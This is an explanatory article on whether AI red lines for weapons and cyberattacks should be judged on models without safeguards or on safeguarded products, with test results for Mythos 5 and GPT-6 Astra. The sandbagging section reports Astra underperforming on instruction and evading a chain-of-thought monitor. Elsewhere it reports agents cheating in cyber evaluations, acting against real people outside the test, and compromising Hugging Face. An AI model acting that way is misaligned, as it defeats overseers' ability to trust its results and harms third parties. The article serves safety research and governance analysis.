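# Should AI weapons and cyberattack red lines be scored on the model without safeguards or on the deployed product?

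## The two red lines and the two versions of a model

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a red line is a limit that an AI system is never supposed to cross. Scientists have proposed such limits as grounds for halting a system's training or release. Two of the proposed lines concern misuse: substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and costly cyberattacks that an AI system carries out on its own. Applying these lines is awkward because companies sell their models with safeguards that block dangerous requests. A tester can score the model without the safeguards or the product with them, and the two scores can differ widely.

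### The wording agreed in Beijing

Both red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series in October 2023. The second meeting, held in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

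Under the weapons line, no AI system may "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The line also rules out breaches of the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, but the wording leaves it unclear whether the AI system or the human actor would be committing the breach. On cyberattacks, the signatories wrote that "No AI system should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks", limiting this to attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Neither line sets a numerical threshold, so whoever applies them must decide what counts as "substantially" or "serious".

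The cyberattack line concerns what a system can do, while the weapons line concerns how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available, which specialists call uplift. Three further lines in the statement cover self-replicating or self-improving without human approval, seeking undue power, and deceiving designers or regulators about the other lines.

Twenty-four people signed the statement, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. They included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science (Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton), the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and the Tsinghua University dean Xue Lan. Two signatories, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, worked at companies that build large models. The statement is not binding, as the newsletter pointed out, and neither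 company took on any concrete duty through it.

After the red lines, the signatories set out a short roadmap for enforcement. They asked governments to begin registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would let each government see the most advanced AI within its borders and limit the spread and operation of dangerous models. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and a country's access to global markets would depend on whether its rules passed an international audit. The signatories also wanted tests for each line to exist before any system had a real chance of crossing it. Developers would have to show, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems stay within the lines.

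The roadmap does not specify which version of a system to test. It is meant to prevent breaches by "developed or deployed systems", which covers a system that has never left the company. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), went further and summarised the lines as a ban on developing such systems at all. But the statement does not define "system", which can mean a trained model alone or a model together with its filters and account rules.

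The group came closer to a testing scheme at its next meeting, in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) repeated that developers must keep what they "develop or deploy" within the Beijing lines, and added early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model might cross or come near a red line. Before deploying a model that exceeds such a level, a developer would have to give the authorities a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. The threshold applies to the model's capabilities, and exceeding it brings closer scrutiny but does not by itself determine whether the model has crossed a red line. AI companies' own rules include similar thresholds, set at levels of dangerous capability where the developer must apply stronger safeguards.

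### How a model becomes a product

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic, are two versions of one model. Anthropic launched them together on June 9, 2026. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the system card, the technical report that accompanied the launch, Anthropic (2026) presented them as two configurations with the same underlying model weights. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it.

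The weights first form during pretraining, when a neural network learns to predict text from an enormous collection. For this model, the collection combined public web pages, private datasets and text written by other models. Knowledge of viruses or software flaws enters the weights at this stage, though a developer can try to keep some of it out by filtering the data.

Further training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. This stage includes refusal training, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights until it tends to refuse dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse is therefore part of the model itself. One common training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good replies. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights based on people's ratings of the model's replies.

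The developer adds classifiers outside the model's weights. These are smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Fable's safeguard against cyberattacks works in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the values it computes while processing text). The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained for the purpose, and the two results together determine whether the conversation continues. Anthropic built the training data for this classifier from harmful cyber exchanges, then added attacks by automated opponents, with most weight on long tasks in which the model takes many steps by itself.

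When a request to Fable is flagged in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have the request blocked and get a coded reason, unless they have chosen the same fallback. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a rival model, and work on building frontier language models.

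Anthropic set the safeguards to err on the side of blocking. It said in its launch announcement that most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, go to Opus 4.8, because a question that helps a vaccine researcher may also help someone making a weapon. Even so, in early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback to Opus 4.8. In those sessions, a Fable customer gets effectively the performance of Mythos.

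Monitoring is slower and may catch a misuse only after the model has answered, which limits further damage but doesn't undo the first answer. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that its staff can find attacks spread over many requests. They also look for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safeguarded product to do what its safeguards should block.

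Account checks determine who can use each configuration. Anyone can use Fable 5. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. It also planned a separate programme for selected biology researchers, who would get the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards in place. The two-version arrangement continued after both models were suspended in June. By September, Fable 5.1 was generally available and Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

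At their fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the scientists of the IDAIS series distinguished "model-level safeguards", such as data filtering and refusal training, from "system-level safeguards", such as classifiers and trusted-access programmes. The English text appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a Chinese news item about the meeting. Model-level safeguards are copied with the weights, while system-level safeguards stay on the company's servers, so a copy of Fable's weights on somebody else's computers would have only its refusal training. The London group judged the safeguards then in use, of both kinds, "far from adequate".

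### What testers remove

If a model refuses to plan the synthesis of a toxin, the tester records a failure but learns little about whether the model could have done it. To measure dangerous ability, testers therefore want the unmitigated model, meaning the trained model without its safeguards. They can switch off classifiers, but refusal training is harder to remove because it changes the model's weights.

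One might expect a copy from before the refusal training to solve this. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, explain why it may not exist. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process, so at no moment is there a finished, capable model that has yet to learn refusal. The developer then has to make a helpful-only version specially for the tests: a version trained or set up not to refuse. By the paper's definition, such a version should refuse nothing, and should be at least as capable as the ordinary model on harmless subjects. (The paper's own use of "model" is broad enough to include content filters, which shows how easily the vocabulary slips.)

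In practice, models tested without safeguards may still refuse some tasks. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had reported cyber tests of its Llama 3.1 models "without guardrails" although the models still declined some tasks, and that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of earlier Claude models without stating how often they still refused. Anthropic's 2026 system card gives more detail. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to do less than its best, on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions. Where this behavior does matter, it lowers the score, so a low score from a supposedly unmitigated model is weaker evidence than a high one.

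Mythos 5 is not the helpful-only version, though its looser safeguards make the two easy to confuse. With no deployment safeguards running, it responded harmlessly to about 97% of Anthropic's standard set of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5 with its classifiers on scored almost the same when tested through the API. This is probably because refusal training handles most of these requests in both configurations, while Fable's extra classifiers target a few specialist fields.

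| Version | Refusal training | Classifiers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | Removed | Off | Testers |
| Mythos 5 | In place | Cyber lifted | Glasswing partners |
| Biology access programme, as planned in June 2026 | In place | Biology and chemistry lifted, cyber in place | Selected researchers |
| Fable 5 | In place | In place | General public |

Anthropic used more than one of these versions in its assessment. Experts who probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons mostly worked with an early helpful-only version. Automated tests of advanced biological design ran on the final Mythos 5, because those tasks did not usually trigger refusals. The reported cyber scores also come from Mythos 5, with its safeguards off. Anthropic reported no such scores for Fable 5 because the classifiers had fired on all the cyber tests. It concluded that Fable 5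 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did. The phrase "tested without safeguards" is therefore ambiguous unless readers know which safeguards were off.

Bowen and colleagues treat the score without safeguards as an estimate of the harm an adversary could do with unrestricted access. The score with safeguards estimates the harm the same adversary could do through the product. They regard this second score as a lower bound because testers cannot try every possible jailbreak, including those not yet invented.

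### The question

Suppose a model without safeguards exceeds a capability threshold for weapons or cyberattacks, but the deployed product blocks that use. Has the developer crossed the red line?

This case is close to a real one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential, and Fable's classifiers are meant to keep that help from the public. But a company's threshold only approximates a red line. Anthropic's, for instance, covers making and deploying a weapon, while the Beijing statement uses the word "design". For cyberattacks, the company placed the model below its top tier, which it reserves for fully autonomous operations with new offensive methods. "The product" is also ambiguous, since a Glasswing partner and an ordinary subscriber use the same weights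 under different rules.

One answer is to score the unmitigated model, so the developer crosses the line once the weights pass the threshold, whatever safeguards surround them. Another is to score the safeguarded product, so the developer stays within the line as long as the safeguards prevent customers from using it dangerously. A third is to score capability together with the release condition, meaning who can access the model and how. The same weights might then stay within the line on the company's guarded servers but cross it once anyone can download them.

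## What models can do with the safeguards off

A model without safeguards is easier to test against the cyberattack red line than against the weapons red line. Testers can have the model attack a simulated network and see whether it takes control. It would be irresponsible to have a model help build a weapon to see whether the weapon works, so developers infer the danger from exam questions, prediction tasks and a small amount of supervised laboratory work.

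### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an AISI paper, describes a network of about 20 computers in four subnets, or separate sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model works alone, so the exercise is directly relevant to the word "autonomously" in the Beijing statement.

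Each attempt has a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI set the limit at 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Models generally get further with a larger budget. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed if an attacker spends more.

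| Model | Release | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10; newer version 6 of 10 |

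Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, succeeding in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second practice network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This network centres on the technology that runs industrial equipment, and the earlier version had failed to finish it.

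These counts are too small to rank the models. Anterola and colleagues calculate that 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The same method gives about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10, so the two ranges overlap. The research organisation Epoch AI also found that people were using one name, Mythos Preview, for two versions of different strength, which led to faulty comparisons. The results do establish that full completion became possible in 2026, after every earlier model had failed.

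The simulated company was an easy target, though, with no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had gained access to them. AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended network.

### Where the companies draw their cyber thresholds

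A model can also be measured against a developer's capability threshold, but the three leading American companies use different thresholds. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the wording each company had published, as groundwork for a common minimum threshold.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations. Critical is much harder to reach, and again either of two abilities is enough:

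- With suitable tools, the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involvement. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
- Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new attack strategy against hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Google DeepMind has a single threshold, based on harm. A model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without yet reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

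Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its scaling policy once described a worrying level of cyber ability but left the threshold and the required safeguards undecided. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber ability and sorts them into tiers, as it did with Mythos 5, but the policy does not require it to add safeguards at any tier.

None of these thresholds matches the Beijing red line. OpenAI's Critical level is harder to reach in one respect, because it requires success against hardened targets. The red line has no such condition, and an attack on a badly defended hospital or manufacturer can also cause serious losses. A model might therefore cross the red line while its developer rates it only High. But the High level also covers the automated discovery of security flaws, which is not itself an attack.

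### The evidence behind GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical. All its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were rated no higher than High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and on September 3 it released the model to the public with safeguards.

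Astra's most impressive score, 100% on ExploitBench, is the least convincing evidence because OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw being tested, then recalled another from memory and used that one. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this newer set, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

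OpenAI based its rating partly on longer exercises against real software, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its security experts gave Astra ordinary research tools and the source code of a widely used browser and of the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Astra could run up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. In 29 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran its own code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the kernel exercise, Astra gained higher privileges within 12 hours.

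Two targets do not by themselves amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including some that used zero-days. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. This may not contradict OpenAI's own findings, since the targets and effort may have differed and "hardened" has no agreed definition. The case for the first condition therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's judgement and on details that the company is withholding until the software's makers have fixed the flaws.

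Later evidence is stronger on the second condition. AISI built a harder range to test whether a model could mount new kinds of attack on a hardened corporate network. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card OpenAI published on November 17, completed all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated only High, failed every one. In the spring, AISI had said it could not tell how Mythos Preview would do against well-defended systems. The new results make this much less uncertain for the newest OpenAI models.

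| Cyber test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI: escaping restricted environments | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| AISI: hardened corporate network | None | 11, then halted |

How well the models avoid detection is less certain. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that current models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect, as reported in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In June, the benchmark paper *AgentCyberRange* (2026) described frontier systems as "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". The systems missed hidden weaknesses, varied a great deal from run to run and left warning signals when defences were in place. Both judgements predate GPT-6 Astra, but evasion was also the weakest part of Irregular's shorter tests of Astra,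 with an average success rate of 52% against 100% for finding and exploiting flaws. A hardened network may have no security team watching it, and an alert team might stop an attack that these tests would count as a success.

A model can also score too high by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and that in one, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Cheating is a reason to distrust a single benchmark score, but it is a poor explanation for Astra's results as a whole, because they come from several testers and OpenAI's experts checked the attacks themselves in the browser and kernel exercises.

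On the most natural reading of the Beijing wording, GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards crosses the cyberattack line. It can find its own way into widely used software, and it completed attacks on AISI's harder range. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had probably crossed the line by April, but only against weak targets, and in "The Last Ones" they started with access to the network. No test measures financial losses, so "serious financial losses" is an inference from what someone who controls a network could do.

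### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic has two levels for the help a model can give people with chemical and biological weapons. At CB-1, a model can give people with basic technical training significant help with known kinds of catastrophic weapon. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 able to do this. At CB-2, a model can give more capable actors, such as a team with expert backing, significant help in producing novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

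The company has also stated that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That is more than CB-1 requires, since such actors already have money and specialists and are harder to help. It does not by itself meet CB-2, which also requires the weapon to be new and exceptionally destructive.

OpenAI draws a similar distinction between High and Critical capability in biology and chemistry. A model is High if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical in the model's system card. It runs mostly biological tests and uses them as indicators for chemical weapons too, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

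For the High level, OpenAI assumes that novices are held back mainly by a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how that helps a scientist see why an experiment has failed. Its four tests therefore consist of questions about laboratory problems. The version of Astra that took them had refusal training, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, which gives a deliberately high estimate of the model's ability. The thresholds are based on the performance of human experts.

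| Questions about | Score as given | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Unwritten know-how | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, though it passed the one for unwritten know-how only because of the refusals. OpenAI suspects this test and the one on unpublished protocols have become too easy to separate strong models. The nonprofit SecureBio also tested Astra with the classifiers off and recorded its highest score yet on a virology test, 57.8%. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another SecureBio test. OpenAI calls the High rating a precaution and says laboratory studies with human participants may change it.

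### What happens at the laboratory bench

A good score on such questions does not show that a novice could do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone, on tasks that together resembled part of the process of producing a virus. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

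The AI group did have higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and in a later analysis the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI had hindered people, to 2.62. So few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The trial also took place in the summer of 2025 with the models of that time, a year before Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra appeared. It is good evidence that written tests can overstate practical help, but its age makes it weak evidence of how much the newest models would help. All the participants were novices. Anthropic's statement about well-resourced actors describes people who may already have the laboratory skill that the participants lacked, and who could find ideas and planning harder than the lab work.

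### Design, and whether to trust a low score

The Beijing weapons line depends on the word "design", and tests of laboratory troubleshooting measure a different skill. OpenAI's tests for the Critical level come closer to measuring design, because they pose the kind of prediction problems that biological designers face, such as how a change to a protein will affect what it does. They use harmless or limited stand-ins and do not require the model to design a weapon. OpenAI ran most of them on both the ordinary version of Astra and a helpful-only version.

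Astra stayed below the threshold on all four:

- It scored 0.53 on predicting how well variants of a harmless viral carrier would package, where OpenAI had set 0.60.
- Its best score on protein function was 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60.
- It reached 0.45 on interactions between viruses and host cells, against 0.75.
- On predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve, lower is better, and its 12.58 was well short of the required 9.40.

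OpenAI called most of these thresholds preliminary and difficult to set, and drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of them. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 on protein function, lower than the ordinary model, so removing refusals does not guarantee that testing will reveal everything a model can do.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether it could catch Astra doing this. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The monitor had caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time under the same instructions.

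Deliberate underperformance was still hard to detect when the monitor read more than the chain of thought. OpenAI gave the first layer of its production monitoring system the full record of each attempt, minus the instruction to underperform. On the knowledge test, the monitor caught almost no deliberate underperformance by either model. On a set of programming tasks, it caught 2.1% of Astra's deliberate failures when the model was told to hide them. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert underperformance reliably.

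OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which the company instructed Astra to evade them. When OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model did not try to hide its underperformance. The findings show that Astra can hide a deliberate failure, but not that it failed deliberately in its biology tests.

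Possible sandbagging matters more for the weapons red line than for the cyber one. A model cannot take over a network by holding back, so the cyber results stand. For weapons, part of the reassurance comes from low scores, and a tester who cannot detect deliberate failure has to give those scores less weight. Test flaws can also inflate scores. OpenAI retired an older protein test partly because early versions of Astra could work out how many of the candidate answers were right from the name of a software setting.

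The two models differ on the weapons red line. If Anthropic's own assessment is right, Mythos 5 without safeguards has crossed it, because significant uplift to well-resourced actors is hard to distinguish from a substantial increase in their ability. The remaining doubt is whether that uplift extends to "design", the word the red line uses, since help with acquiring or using a weapon would not necessarily count. The public evidence on GPT-6 Astra justifies caution, but not the conclusion that it has crossed the line. The model answers laboratory questions at or above expert level, but it fell short on every test close to design. No published trial has yet measured how much either model improves what people can do in a laboratory.

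## The case for scoring the model without safeguards

If only the model without safeguards counts, test results show that GPT-6 Astra has already crossed the cyberattack line. Mythos 5 has probably crossed the weapons line too, according to Anthropic's assessment. Classifiers and account checks might affect what the developer is allowed to do next, but they could not change either result.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) state this view most clearly in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which defines red lines as thresholds based on unacceptable model capabilities, "regardless of any mitigations". They cite the Beijing statement as the most relevant source, but warn that no definition of the term is universally accepted. By contrast, they define a capability threshold as combining capabilities with the safeguards that would be adequate for them.

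### "Be able to" and "increase"

The cyberattack line says that no system should "be able to" carry out certain attacks, and a system can have an ability that it never uses. The power-seeking line, by contrast, describes conduct, saying that no system should "take actions" to gain undue power. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a magazine printing of the later Venice statement, adds a bracketed note that describes the Beijing lines as "prohibiting development" of systems that can do the forbidden things. In the Venice text, IDAIS also wanted a longer-term international regime to "prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks".

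The difficulty is the word "system", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses for a model together with its tools, interfaces and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps). That definition could include classifiers. A car sold with an electronic speed limiter raises the same problem. Its engine could push it to 300 kilometres an hour, but the limiter stops it at 250, so whether the car can go faster depends on whether the limiter counts as part of it.

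Even so, the broad meaning only partly protects a developer. The line applies to every AI system, and the Beijing roadmap includes systems that a company has developed but not deployed. A company that makes a helpful-only version for its testers, or runs the model internally with the classifiers off, has a system that lacks safeguards that the public product has. Nothing in the statement exempts these versions, so anyone who wants to score only the public product has to explain why they don't count.

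The statement's deception line counts against this reading. It forbids systems that mislead people about their "likelihood or capability to cross any of the preceding red lines", which would be an odd phrase if having the capability already counted as crossing. The scientists may have written loosely, since they were drafting a short consensus statement and not a treaty, but the phrase is still a reason not to rest the whole case on a verb.

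The weapons red line supports this view much less. A model can "increase the ability of actors" only if its help reaches someone. Those actors could be employees, vetted partners or people who stole the model, as well as ordinary customers, so a product that refuses to help the public may still increase somebody's ability. But whether it does depends on who can reach the model, which a capability score doesn't measure.

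Some advocates of red lines read the weapons line as a ban on behaviour rather than knowledge. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), a post on the OECD's AI policy site, treats help with biological weapons as a forbidden behaviour. The system must be designed to refuse all such requests, whatever a user tries. A model that could help but never did would meet this standard. The standard is still demanding, because the system must withstand jailbreaks and its safety can't be "dependent on fragile safeguards".

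### A trigger for halting training

Red lines are supposed to give grounds for halting training as well as for blocking release, and a score of the finished product would come too late to halt training. A company about to release a model has a product whose safeguards testers can attack. During training it has only checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. It has no customers to vet, the classifiers may not exist yet, and a probe like Fable's has to be fitted to the particular model.

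METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a powerful model can do damage before release if it is stolen or if the company's own staff misuse it. A test timed for release may come too late for both. METR accepts that testing before release suits products whose main danger comes from their users.

The Beijing red lines were clearly meant to cover training. According to IDAIS, the scientists' roadmap aims at "preventing development and deployment" of systems that breach the lines. In Venice, the scientists suggested that governments could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before any further training of a model that exceeds an early-warning threshold.

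Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts about this in the autumn of 2024, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts were readier to halt development over a red line than over a capability threshold:

| Statement | Red lines | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Such thresholds should exist | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| They should help decide whether to pause development | 0.93 | 0.50 |
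| They should help decide whether to withdraw a deployed system | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| A company that exceeds one should pause | 1.27 | 0.83, if it cannot add adequate safeguards |

The survey gave participants the definitions before asking the questions, so the answers show what experts thought a red line of this kind should do, not that they would have defined it this way themselves. The experts also supported capability thresholds, which take safeguards into account, slightly more than red lines.

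The argument from timing rules out only safeguards aimed at customers. A company can still protect a model during training by isolating its computers, encrypting the checkpoints and monitoring what the model does. Under a strict version of the view, these protections don't count, and the developer has crossed the line and must stop once the model has the forbidden ability. Under a conditional version, the developer must halt if the model's score without safeguards crosses the line, but safeguards can end the halt.

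Most published proposals make their red lines conditional on safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls for "tripwire capabilities" at which development or deployment stops until effective safeguards are in place. It proposes detecting them with costly "limit evals", such as a test of whether a model could take an amateur through the whole process of designing and deploying a bioweapon. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, 27 governments and the European Union took a similar approach, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk would be unacceptable "without safeguards in place", which implies that safeguards could make it acceptable.

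A conditional halt needs a rule for ending it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, gives an example from the AI company Magic. Magic promised to halt development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities were ready, which the review considered a clear policy. But for a model that had passed a "red-line", Magic mentioned pausing "in the worst case" until it had mitigated or contained the danger. The review criticized Magic for not specifying how much containment would be enough or what exactly would trigger the pause.

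### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) accepts part of the argument from timing. The company rates the model without safeguards, using a version that almost never refuses and has the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

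OpenAI applied this rule to Astra in August 2026. Before it had confirmed the Critical rating, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. That is close to what the Beijing group wanted when it put the burden of proof on developers. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, less than a week before it released Astra.

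Astra's possible capability rating was only one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for the slowdown. The second was a break-in by other OpenAI agents, which had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its September account, OpenAI connects the two-week pause with the break-in. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls.

OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the document on August 18. Whether OpenAI obeyed its own instruction to halt depends on whether the controls it was introducing that month met a Critical standard, and OpenAI itself was the judge of that.

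OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, seemed stricter because it barred the company from training a model further while the model remained at critical risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this had left room to hope OpenAI would see a need to remove the dangerous ability itself. The 2025 version made clear that OpenAI would rely on safeguards instead. Mowshowitz called this a large retreat, doubted that the safeguards would hold, and expected them mostly to buy time against biological misuse.

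OpenAI therefore holds a conditional version of this view, in which the score without safeguards starts the process and sufficient safeguards can end it. Anthropic seems to give the score less weight in deciding whether to stop work. In August it said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither company accepts that a model should be forbidden solely because it has a dangerous ability.

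One objection to ignoring safeguards is that developers would lose their reason to build them. The experts in the 2024 survey wanted companies to have incentives to improve safeguards (1.20 on the same scale), and a score that ignores safeguards seems to remove those incentives. This is a good objection to the strict version, because a company that can never sell a model gains little by adding safeguards to it, although it would gain by training the dangerous ability out.

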